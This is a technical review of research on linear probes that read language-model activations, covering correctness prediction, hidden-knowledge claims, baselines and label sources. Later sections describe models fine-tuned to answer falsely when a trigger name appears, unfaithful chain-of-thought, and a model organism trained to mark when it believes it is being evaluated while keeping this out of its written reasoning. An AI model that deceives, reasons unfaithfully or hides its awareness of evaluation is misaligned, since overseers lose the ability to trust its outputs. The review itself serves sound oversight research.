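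On factual disagreement items, each model's own activations predicted its correctness better than other models' activations did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. In a further comparison that included the larger Qwen-3-32B, the statistically significant gains ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the figures imply a rise from about 0.50 to 0.53, so even its own activations barely predicted its correctness. On mathematics, a model's own activations had no advantage, and outside probes often did better on one of the two datasets.

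The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onwards, which would fit each model retrieving its own stored facts. But the choice of test items may exaggerate this advantage. A peer probe trained on all items learns that signs of the peer's success usually predict the target's success, but those signs are misleading on disagreement items. Some of the advantage could therefore come from misleading information in the peer's activations rather than useful information in the target's. That would still suggest that activations contain something specific to each model.

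### When a baseline matches the probe

A tie with a surface baseline doesn't show that the activations are empty. In the example with the word "ever", I(H; Y | S) is zero even if the model knows all 100 answers, because the wording already provides the same information. Noël says that the results for meaningless directions are "not an emptiness claim", and Devbunova doesn't deny that models may represent evaluation. A tie means that we can't tell from the benchmark whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or the wording.

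Researchers could get better evidence that the activations carry additional information by using a crossed design, in which wording varies independently of the intended property. A probe that follows wording would then score at chance, while one that follows the intended property would score above it. If researchers can't build such items, they can train one classifier on the text and another on the text and activations together. If the second does better on new items, the activations add information that the text features missed.

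It is harder to get evidence that the information is absent. Researchers would need to find that several kinds of probe fail on crossed items, at every layer and at more than one token position. They would also need to show that their method could have detected a signal of a given size. Even then, they would have ruled out only the kinds of signal those probes could read.

A negative result can mislead, as in the compliance study. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.507 on the crossed cases when it had to give its verdict in a single token, and the best reported probe on its activations reached 0.616. When Sadhu and colleagues let the model reason step by step, it scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 templates. The model could apply many of the rules, but perhaps only by working through them over many tokens. In that case, an activation recorded before the reasoning wouldn't contain the result.

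### Beating the baseline on constructed examples

A probe can also beat its surface baselines and still detect the wrong property. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning actually produced its answer. Reasoning that did not produce the answer is called unfaithful. Human annotations of unfaithful reasoning are scarce, so researchers often construct examples. In one common method, a model either solves a mathematics problem or receives the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. The two resulting texts end with the same correct answer, and the probe never sees the instruction.

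Probes could distinguish the two kinds of text in all seven models tested. In five of the models, surface-feature baselines were near chance, so the probes seemed to detect something deeper. The researchers then applied probes from two of the models to reasoning that human annotators had judged faithful or unfaithful. They analysed correct and incorrect answers separately, because 69% of the unfaithful examples had incorrect answers and a probe could otherwise succeed by detecting errors. The probes did not transfer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC averaged over layers was 0.431 on incorrect answers and 0.557 on correct ones, neither significantly above chance. Angdembay and colleagues conclude that "within-distribution detectability is not construct validity", meaning that a probe can separate the constructed examples without measuring the property they are supposed to represent.

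For another set of examples, the researchers took problems that a model had answered incorrectly and asked them again with a hint at the correct answer. They kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, and compared these with problems it had solved without a hint. Surface cues were more predictive in this set. For Llama, a probe on the completed reasoning reached 0.752, but a probe on the question alone reached 0.646 and a text classifier 0.611.

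Yet Llama's probe transferred to the human annotations of incorrect answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.413 for the question-only probe and 0.476 for the text classifier. This difference was clearer on the separately sourced labels than on the original examples. The effect is modest and depends on the model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on the same kind of mathematics examples scored 0.484 on the annotations, although probes trained on logic questions did transfer in an exploratory test.

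## Claims that a model knows more than it says

A model has hidden knowledge, in the usual sense, if its activations contain correct answers that its outputs don't express. The evidence is typically a gap between two scores on the same items. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which tests whether models can identify the direction of a causal relation, writes the gap as

Δ = Acc_probe − Acc_out

The gap between what a model knows and what it says can be measured as the share of items on which a probe gives the correct answer minus the share on which the model's own Yes/No probabilities do. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found positive gaps for two model families. *Structured but Silent* (2026) extends the comparison from facts to judgements about which capabilities a user's request calls for.

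A positive Δ doesn't establish hidden knowledge by itself. The probe may score higher because researchers fitted it to the labels, or the outputs may contain the same information in a form that the scoring doesn't count.

### Disagreements between probes and outputs

By 2023, several studies had found probes slightly more accurate than the answers of the models they read, and some compared the mismatch to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements one by one. They used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three sets of questions with two possible answers each: *BoolQ*, the science questions of SciQ and the factual claims of CREAK. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

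| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

Both methods do about as well on BoolQ as always answering "yes", so the gap between them there is little evidence about knowledge. The gap is larger on the other two datasets.

Liu and colleagues sorted the items by how much probability the probe and the model's output each gave to the correct answer. They used the word "deception", in quotation marks, only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Only CREAK had a substantial number of these, and it also had many cases where the probe was wrong. Most disagreements involved uncertainty on at least one side. On BoolQ and SciQ, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. The weighted average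 of the two also beat the probe on SciQ, so the output contained information the probe had missed.

### Choosing among thirty answers

The title of a later study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), gave the claim its familiar form. The researchers trained probes on correctness labels for answers that four models had written freely. The probes worked best when reading at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, reading there instead of at the last token raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85. The best score based on the model's own logits reached 0.75. P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct, reached 0.74.

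To test for hidden knowledge, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. They compared its choice with the model's default answer (greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step) and with the most frequent of the 30. The table gives the accuracies for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

| Questions | Default answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
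|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 67% | 71% |
| Usually answered correctly | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Right and wrong answers about equally common | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| Usually answered with the same error, but correctly at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |

In an example from the last row, the question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once, but the probe picked "Blaenavon".

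The researchers used the answer key to decide which questions belong in the last row, so its result is weaker evidence than it looks. The most frequent answer is wrong on all of these questions by definition, so almost any other rule would do better. A random choice is a fairer comparison, and it scored 15%, still far below the probe's 53%. Over all questions, the probe beat the most frequent answer by four points. For the version of Mistral without instruction training, the probe scored 62%, slightly below both alternatives, although it led by 11 points on mathematics. None of the alternatives chose an answer by its logits or by P(True), so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain required activations.

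The probes also transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. They scored each test by the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, to allow for signals that reverse direction. Most results were above 0.5, but this measure can't fall below 0.5. When they subtracted the score of the best logit-based method, which needs no training, little was left except between datasets that call for similar skills, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about film roles. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had already reported that probes for made-up content failed to transfer between tasks. It suggested that either the probes had fitted quirks of each dataset or models have no consistent signal to find.

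A later study, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), questions what such probes detect. It corrupted activations at each layer and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Correct answers and errors that arise from strong associations depended on nearly the same internal pathways. The study concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored information, which may be false. On this account, a probe could separate confident recall from guessing and still miss errors like "Caerleon" if the model recalls them the same way it recalls facts.

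### A definition of hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, supplied the definition that earlier studies lacked. They start from the ability to rank correct answers to a question above plausible incorrect ones. Let *S*(q, a) be any score for answer *a* to question *q*, and let Ω be the set of all pairs of a correct answer *a* and an incorrect answer *a′*. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to that score, is the share of pairs in the right order:

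K = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) / (number of pairs in Ω)

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise. The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question.

External scores use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while internal scores also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

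One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows three scores from Gemma-2-9B for the six candidate answers:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
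| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight, although it gives both correct answers a probability below 0.5 and would classify them as incorrect at that threshold. K doesn't depend on a threshold. Because K compares answers to the same question, a probe can't raise it merely by recognising easy questions.

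### The *Inside-Out* experiment

Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. If a model didn't produce the correct answer, which happened for 64% of questions on average, they added it from the source database.

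Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B, labelled every answer by comparing it with the one in the database. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated that the labelling was at least 99.7% accurate. Precision is more informative than accuracy here because most answers are obviously wrong. Depending on the relation, 91% to 100% of the answers Qwen marked correct were correct. Exact string matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers.

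The internal score came from a linear probe that read the question together with a candidate answer. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They used only questions that the model answered correctly by default, so that its activations would probably contain the relevant knowledge. They used the default answer as the correct example and sampled the incorrect one at a high temperature, which makes unlikely answers more common. They chose which layer to probe using a separate development set. The three external scores were the model's probability of writing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

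The probe gave a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The best external score was always P(True), and the probe's average relative lead over it was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, or 40% overall. For example, a K of 0.7 against 0.5 would be a relative lead of 40%. In a smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 sampled answers per question, the lead was 12.5%.

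On 56% of questions, all 1,000 of the model's samples were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the added correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to assign the answer a probability below 1%. Random scores would sometimes put the added answer first too, especially on questions with few distinct candidates, so not all of the 9% is evidence of knowledge. However, the training method makes it unlikely that the probe had simply learned to favour high-probability answers, and such a probe would have ranked these answers low.

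Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers brought a smaller benefit. The models' default answers were right on 21.2% of questions and the probe's choices on 23.7%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the candidates, the probe's choices were right on 32.0%.

### The asymmetry of supervision

Researchers usually fit the probe to hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model answers from a prompt alone. Part of any gap between the probe and the model's answers may therefore come from what the probe learned from the labels. *Structured but Silent* compares a probe with the model's stated classifications, a kind of comparison that is particularly prone to this problem. The probe can learn the researchers' category boundaries from the labelled examples, while the model has to infer them from the prompt.

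Liu and colleagues recognised the asymmetry and fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's outputs beat the probe on the original model by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, and lost to it by 1.7% on BoolQ. Training both therefore removed the probe's advantage on two of the three datasets, which shows that the ranking of the two methods can depend heavily on which one gets the labels. It doesn't prove that the original outputs contained everything the probe found, because fine-tuning changes the whole model and may add knowledge.

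Gekhman and colleagues used different people and products in the training and test questions so that the labels couldn't teach their probe the test answers. As a check, they trained classifiers on the text alone, using word frequencies or the model's initial token vectors. On a balanced test, these classifiers were right 49.1% to 50.9% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a probe on activations from Qwen3-32B. The probe had therefore not just memorised facts or learned what correct answers look like.

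But a probe can also learn from labels how to combine many weak signals, or how strict the judge is about an answer such as "Volvo" when the database lists "Volvo Buses". None of the external scores was trained on labels. By the study's definition, the probe must beat every external score, including any that researchers could train. For example, they could train a small classifier on the same 2,000 questions, with the three output scores as input. Gekhman and colleagues call their result a lower bound because a better probe might find more. But a better external score might also find more, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 40%.

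### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, looked for where the information is lost between a model's activations and its answer. Their test has 1,200 items, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion. Half the conclusions follow from the premises, and the rest differ from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model must answer YES or NO.

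Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so it was right on 50% of them. The items come from 30 logical structures, each written out on 20 topics. Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on 29 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe had an AUROC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. By the usual reasoning, the model would have a lot of hidden knowledge.

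They then calculated the logit margin between YES and NO, which had an AUROC of 0.887. The margin can be informative even though the model always gives the same answer. Suppose the margins for two valid conclusions are 5 and 4, and those for two invalid ones are 3 and 2. All four are above zero, so the model answers YES every time. But both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, so a threshold of 3.5 would make every answer correct. In the experiment, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

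Villuri and colleagues fitted a single number, the threshold, on 29 structures at a time. This raised accuracy on the held-out structures from 50% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same result without labels, but it requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid. A misplaced threshold therefore accounted for about 31 of the 40 points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

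Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%. They moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. When the model reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe's.

The probe's lead over the margin shrank in larger models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
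| Accuracy of free-form answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES and NO are allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

By contrast, the 8B model's free-form accuracy fell because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. A researcher who compared the probe only with its free-form replies would have found a gap unrelated to what the model could work out.

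The wording of the prompt also moved the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. But a new threshold couldn't fix every prompt. When the answers were arbitrary letters instead of words like YES and NO, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of options, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse.

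Only part of the probe's signal came from logic. Without the premises, a probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, since some altered sentences are implausible in themselves. The premises mattered most when the edit swapped the roles of two things but kept the same words, where the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. A probe on Phi-3.5-mini's activations reached 0.990 on the whole test, so the 0.6B model's activations were not the best source of the answers.

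### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent knowledge

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to distinguish three possible explanations when a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Explanation | Logit margin | Probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks items well | ranks items well | a new threshold |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks items well | access to activations |
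| Absent | near chance | near chance | neither |

Only concealed knowledge is hidden in the sense that it is missing from the model's outputs. The label "absent" is slightly too strong, because a linear probe's failure to find knowledge doesn't show that the model lacks it.

To test the scheme on a problem without implausible sentences, they described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position. Each false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone did not show whether it was false, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so neither was far above chance. On paths of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

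The result for short paths fits the study's main message less well than the logic test does. The probe beat the margin by 0.118, the largest such gap Villuri and colleagues report, although they present the result as a smaller version of the same pattern. The margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's. A new threshold would help very little, so this case is closer to concealment than to miscalibration.

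### When models write their own answers

Orgad and colleagues had let models write freely, so Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusions. They compared probes with a baseline that used ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. They first labelled answers as correct if they shared enough keywords with the reference. On new structures, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856.

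Two large language models then relabelled the answers by meaning. Under a strict standard, the share of answers labelled correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. For the 4B model, the visible features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818. The keyword labels had depended partly on an answer's wording, and this had created a false signal that persisted on new structures. Even with better labels, the visible features scored higher because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions.

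This is a reason to be cautious about earlier work, but it doesn't refute that work. Orgad and colleagues also used string matching for most datasets, though they checked it by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. They excluded responses from which they couldn't extract a valid answer. An incorrect trivia answer such as "Caerleon" looks much like a correct one, so length and completeness should reveal less about whether a trivia answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues didn't run their ten-feature baseline on those trivia answers.

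### Weighing the two studies

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the logits. *Inside-Out* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, but the studies differ in several ways that affect the result:

| | Gekhman and colleagues | Villuri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | recall a fact | check a conclusion against given premises |
| Models | 7B to 9B, with a smaller test at 32B | 0.6B to 8B |
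| Comparison | answers to the same question | items across the whole test |
| Best score from outputs | P(True) | YES–NO logit margin |
| Probe's relative lead | 12.5% to 57% | about 9% at 0.6B, 1% at 4B and 8B |

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, and adding the same number to every score leaves that order unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also included a logit margin in their comparison. They calculated P(True) from the logits of two options, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so ranking answers by P(True) is the same as ranking them by the difference between those logits. The gap remained after this comparison.

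However, the choice of letters may have put the outputs at a disadvantage. Villuri and colleagues found that margins became unreliable when arbitrary letters stood for the answers. P(True) wasn't reversed in *Inside-Out*, since it was the best external score, but scoring with the words "correct" and "incorrect" might have ranked the answers better. Repeating the experiment with several answer formats would test this.

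The tasks may account for much of the remaining difference. In the logic test, everything the model needs is in the prompt, and by 4B parameters it answers so well that a probe has little room to improve. In the recall task, the models' default answers were right only about a fifth of the time. Villuri and colleagues note that they haven't tested natural tasks with noisy labels. Their results show that an accuracy gap alone doesn't establish hidden knowledge. *Inside-Out* has better evidence for a gap in ranking, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it hasn't yet shown that gap against an output score trained on the same labels.

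### What a gap claim should report

A probe's AUROC belongs beside the AUROC of the logit margin, and its accuracy beside the accuracy of the outputs. Setting 0.964 against 50%, as one easily might for Qwen3-0.6B, compares a measure that ignores the threshold with one that depends on it. Beyond that, a claim of hidden knowledge needs the following:

- Output scores from several prompts and answer formats, including P(True) where the model can judge a proposed answer, and separate figures for forced and free-form replies.
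- An output baseline that learns from the probe's training labels. At a minimum this is a fitted threshold. Worked examples in the prompt, a classifier on the output scores or a fine-tuned model would be stronger.
- A surface baseline that sees the question and any written answer, together with a check of the labels by hand, since patterned errors in a key can create a gap by themselves.
- Rankings of candidate answers to the same question, where a question has several.
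- A confidence interval for the difference between the probe and the best output score, calculated by resampling whole groups of related items. For the 8B model in the logic test, the interval for the lead of 0.008 ran from almost exactly zero to 0.019.

The report should also count the items that only the probe got right and the items that only the model got right. Villuri and colleagues give enough figures to do this for the 4B model. It answered 82 of the 1,200 items incorrectly, and the probe was right on 52 of those (63.4%) and wrong on 30. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, or about 60 errors, so it also got about 30 items wrong that the model had right. Counting only the model's mistakes gives 52 apparent cases of hidden knowledge, but the probe's net gain was about 22 items.

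## Labels from outside the benchmark

Counting the items that only the probe gets right is informative only if the key is correct on those items. Researchers can't use the key to check itself, so they have looked for labels elsewhere. The table orders the main sources roughly by how far they separate a probe's target from the evaluation the probe is meant to check.

| Source of labels | What it removes | What can remain |
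|---|---|---|
| New items from the same annotators | memorised items | the annotators' habits, fixed wording |
| New templates | cues from fixed wording | the annotators' habits |
| Another dataset | habits and cues peculiar to one dataset | difficulty, similar formats, widespread errors |
| Fresh annotators | the first annotators' own errors | widespread errors, surface cues in the items |
| Construction by the researcher | annotators' errors and beliefs | traces of the construction |
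| Planted knowledge | doubt about what researchers taught the model | side effects of the extra training |
| Records of the training data | doubt about what the model could have learned | the key's verdict on each answer |

New templates can expose a probe that learned the annotators' habit of marking every "always" question "no", though new items from the same annotators won't. Suppose researchers replace "always" with "at all times", keep the old labels, and test a probe that responds only to the literal word. The probe now answers the 100 mislabelled questions correctly, so its score against the key falls from 100% to 90%. The drop shows that the probe relied on the wording, but it looks like a failure to generalise, and it leaves the errors in the key uncorrected.

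New annotators without the habit would correct the errors it caused in the key. They would still make common errors, such as taking Sydney for the capital of Australia, and any surface cues in the items would remain. If researchers recheck only the items where the model's output differs from the key, they will find the errors that lowered the model's score and miss those that the model repeated. Relabelling a random sample, with the key and the output hidden from the annotators, avoids this bias.

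### Testing on another dataset

Testing a probe on another dataset usually changes the annotators, wording and topics all at once. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested probes for correctness labels this way in *No Answer Needed*. They studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded each model's activation at the end of a question, before it had written anything. The probe was the difference between the average activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it answered incorrectly. They built it on TriviaQA and tested it on five other sets of questions. They chose the layer using 10,000 TriviaQA questions set aside for this, so the other datasets didn't influence the choice.

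Their text baseline had the same training labels as the probe but saw only an embedding of each question. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the six models for four of the five new datasets and TriviaQA itself:

| Test questions | Probe | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| When a notable person was born | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
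| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The text baseline beat the probe in five of the six models on TriviaQA, but the probe beat the baseline in all six on cities, birth years and simple arithmetic. This suggests that the baseline had learned patterns specific to TriviaQA. A researcher who tested only on that dataset could have concluded instead that the activations add nothing to the text.

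The probe was near chance on GSM8K even when trained on the full set of about 48,500 TriviaQA questions, although as few as 160 were enough for robust results on other datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that recalling facts and reasoning about numbers may involve different internal signals of correctness.

The probe may transfer between datasets because it detects confidence or familiarity rather than correctness. Among one model's correct answers about birth years, the probe gave its highest scores to those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that models answered with "I don't know", which the researchers counted as incorrect, tended to have very low scores. The researchers acknowledge that both results fit this explanation. Questions about famous subjects are easier in many datasets, so a probe for familiarity would transfer among them even if different people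 had written each answer key. The largest model could also report some of this information. On simple arithmetic, its stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* compared about 1,500 probes for truth labels on Llama-2-13b-chat, a model from 2023. It built the probes by combining eight ways of finding a direction, 18 training datasets and ten layers, and tested each probe on every dataset. It scored them by recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe used the difference between average activations on a topic-classification dataset, and its recovered accuracy averaged 92.8%.

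Recovered accuracy can make weak probes look good. If the best probe trained on a yes/no dataset is right 62% of the time, guessing recovers 50/62, or about 81%. If the best probe is right 95% of the time, guessing recovers only 53%. When readers raised this concern, the researcher replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the write-up. The transfer results also clustered by the three papers the datasets came from, which used different prompt formats, so some of the apparent generality may come from shared formats. Two-class probes later transferred poorly in the sAwMIL study, which is a reason not to extend the 2023 result to newer models.

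### Labels set by construction

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by creating the property they want to detect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* does this with arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. A program generated 500 problems and calculated every intermediate result, then made versions in which an earlier step contains a wrong value. It used five types of error, such as adding 1 to the correct value or multiplying it by 10. The probe's label is 1 if the program inserted an error and 0 if it didn't, so it doesn't depend on an annotator's belief or the model's answer.

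The probes detected inserted errors with AUROCs of at least 0.98 across five model variants with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the researchers left one type of error out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91. This held even for values wrong by only 1, which look about as plausible as correct ones. The probes therefore generalised beyond the kinds of wrong value in their training data.

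The researchers then used a second label for the damage an error did. It is 1 if the model gets the final answer wrong after the corrupted step but right after the clean one. The same probes predicted this label with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. They could not predict whether the model would go on to fail, even from activations that clearly separated corrupted from clean contexts. The two results could differ because the labels for the probe and for the model's behaviour had different sources.

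The null result has limits. The four standard models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the reasoning variant solved 12.8%, so few problems could show any damage. A probe that gives almost every corrupted context a high score also has little variation for predicting which errors do harm, and a probe trained directly on the damage label might do better. The positive result is also narrow, because it concerns a flaw in the context rather than the answer to the problem. A model could register that two numbers are inconsistent without knowing the right one. Researchers can also construct labels by altering a model's activations instead of its input, which makes the probe's label part of a causal test.

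### Models trained to answer falsely

To test whether a probe finds knowledge that a model doesn't express, researchers need a model whose outputs differ from the truth in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". For addition, Bob's rule is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high. Given 23 + 45, the model should accept 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob.

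The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's answer have the same labels, and tested them on Bob's, where the two can differ. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer rather than the truth would reproduce Bob's errors. The test is stricter than Jayabahu's mixed fitting because the training data includes no examples from the untruthful context.

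They measured the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovers:

recovered share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling and floor are the AUROCs of two last-layer probes, both scored against the true answers. The ceiling probe was trained on true labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor probe on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. The best method, a logistic regression that used each question twice, once with each possible answer attached, recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling on Bob's prompts.

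A harder version trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates cases where people can verify only simple answers. The average AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The probe recovered about 0.26 of the 0.34 between floor and ceiling, or 75% when calculated from unrounded figures.

These results look like the opposite of Jayabahu's, whose probe, trained only on truthful trials, ranked deceptive ones almost perfectly backwards. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. Jayabahu's result came from the last layer, while Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose above-chance performance on the training distribution was at least 95% of the best layer's. They also found that probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Their rule for choosing a layer uses no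 labels from Bob's contexts, so it doesn't tune the probe to the test.

The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. On the hard version, the best method recovered 88% for multiplication but only 40% for SciQ, a set of science questions. For a dataset about capital cities, the recovered share was −103%. The models had barely learned Bob's rule from fine-tuning on that dataset, so the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) were close together and small differences produced extreme ratios. Researchers therefore need to check that a model has learned the planted behaviour before using it to judge a probe.

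The wording of the prompts also affected the results. For Mistral 7B, the average recovered share over all methods fell from 63% with one prompt template per dataset to 41% with a mixture of at least ten. It returned to 61% when the researchers put the varied text in a standard format that ended by asking whether the statement was correct. A probe's success with a single template can therefore overstate how easily it will find the same knowledge in more varied text.

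Mallen and colleagues also looked for untruthful behaviour without deciding which answers were true. They recorded the probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the scores were on other prompts. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The method worked less well on datasets where the model behaved similarly for both names, which suggests it was responding to at least some of the change in behaviour and not only to the name.

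The quirky models can output answers that differ from the truth, but the experiments still take the truth from an answer key. The true labels came from ordinary datasets or calculations, and fine-tuning on Alice's answers taught the models to reproduce them. The experiments are good evidence that a probe can recover the true answer when a model has been trained to output a false one. They give less reason to trust a probe on questions where what the model has learned to treat as true differs from the key.

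### A marker for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness poses a harder problem, because nobody has a correct label for each prompt. A prompt's source shows whether it is a test, but not whether the model recognised it as one. Asking the model changes the input and may cause it to recognise the test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the missing label in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have some property so that they can study that property under controlled conditions.

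They trained Qwen3.5-27B on roughly 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models. According to the documents, these models add a section sign to their responses whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training discouraged Qwen3.5-27B from discussing evaluations or the sign in its written reasoning. The label for a prompt is whether the sign appears in the response.

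How often the sign appears depends on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of responses when the system prompt said only that the model belonged to the fictional family. The rate rose to 94.3% when the prompt added that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when it said that this was not an evaluation.

The researchers tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes and two newer techniques, one that translates activations into likely words and one that trains a copy of the model to answer questions about those activations. They built all of these on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the sign meant. Across four datasets, the best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 and the best word-based readout had 0.717. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the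 best of many readouts on the same four datasets. In one dataset, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

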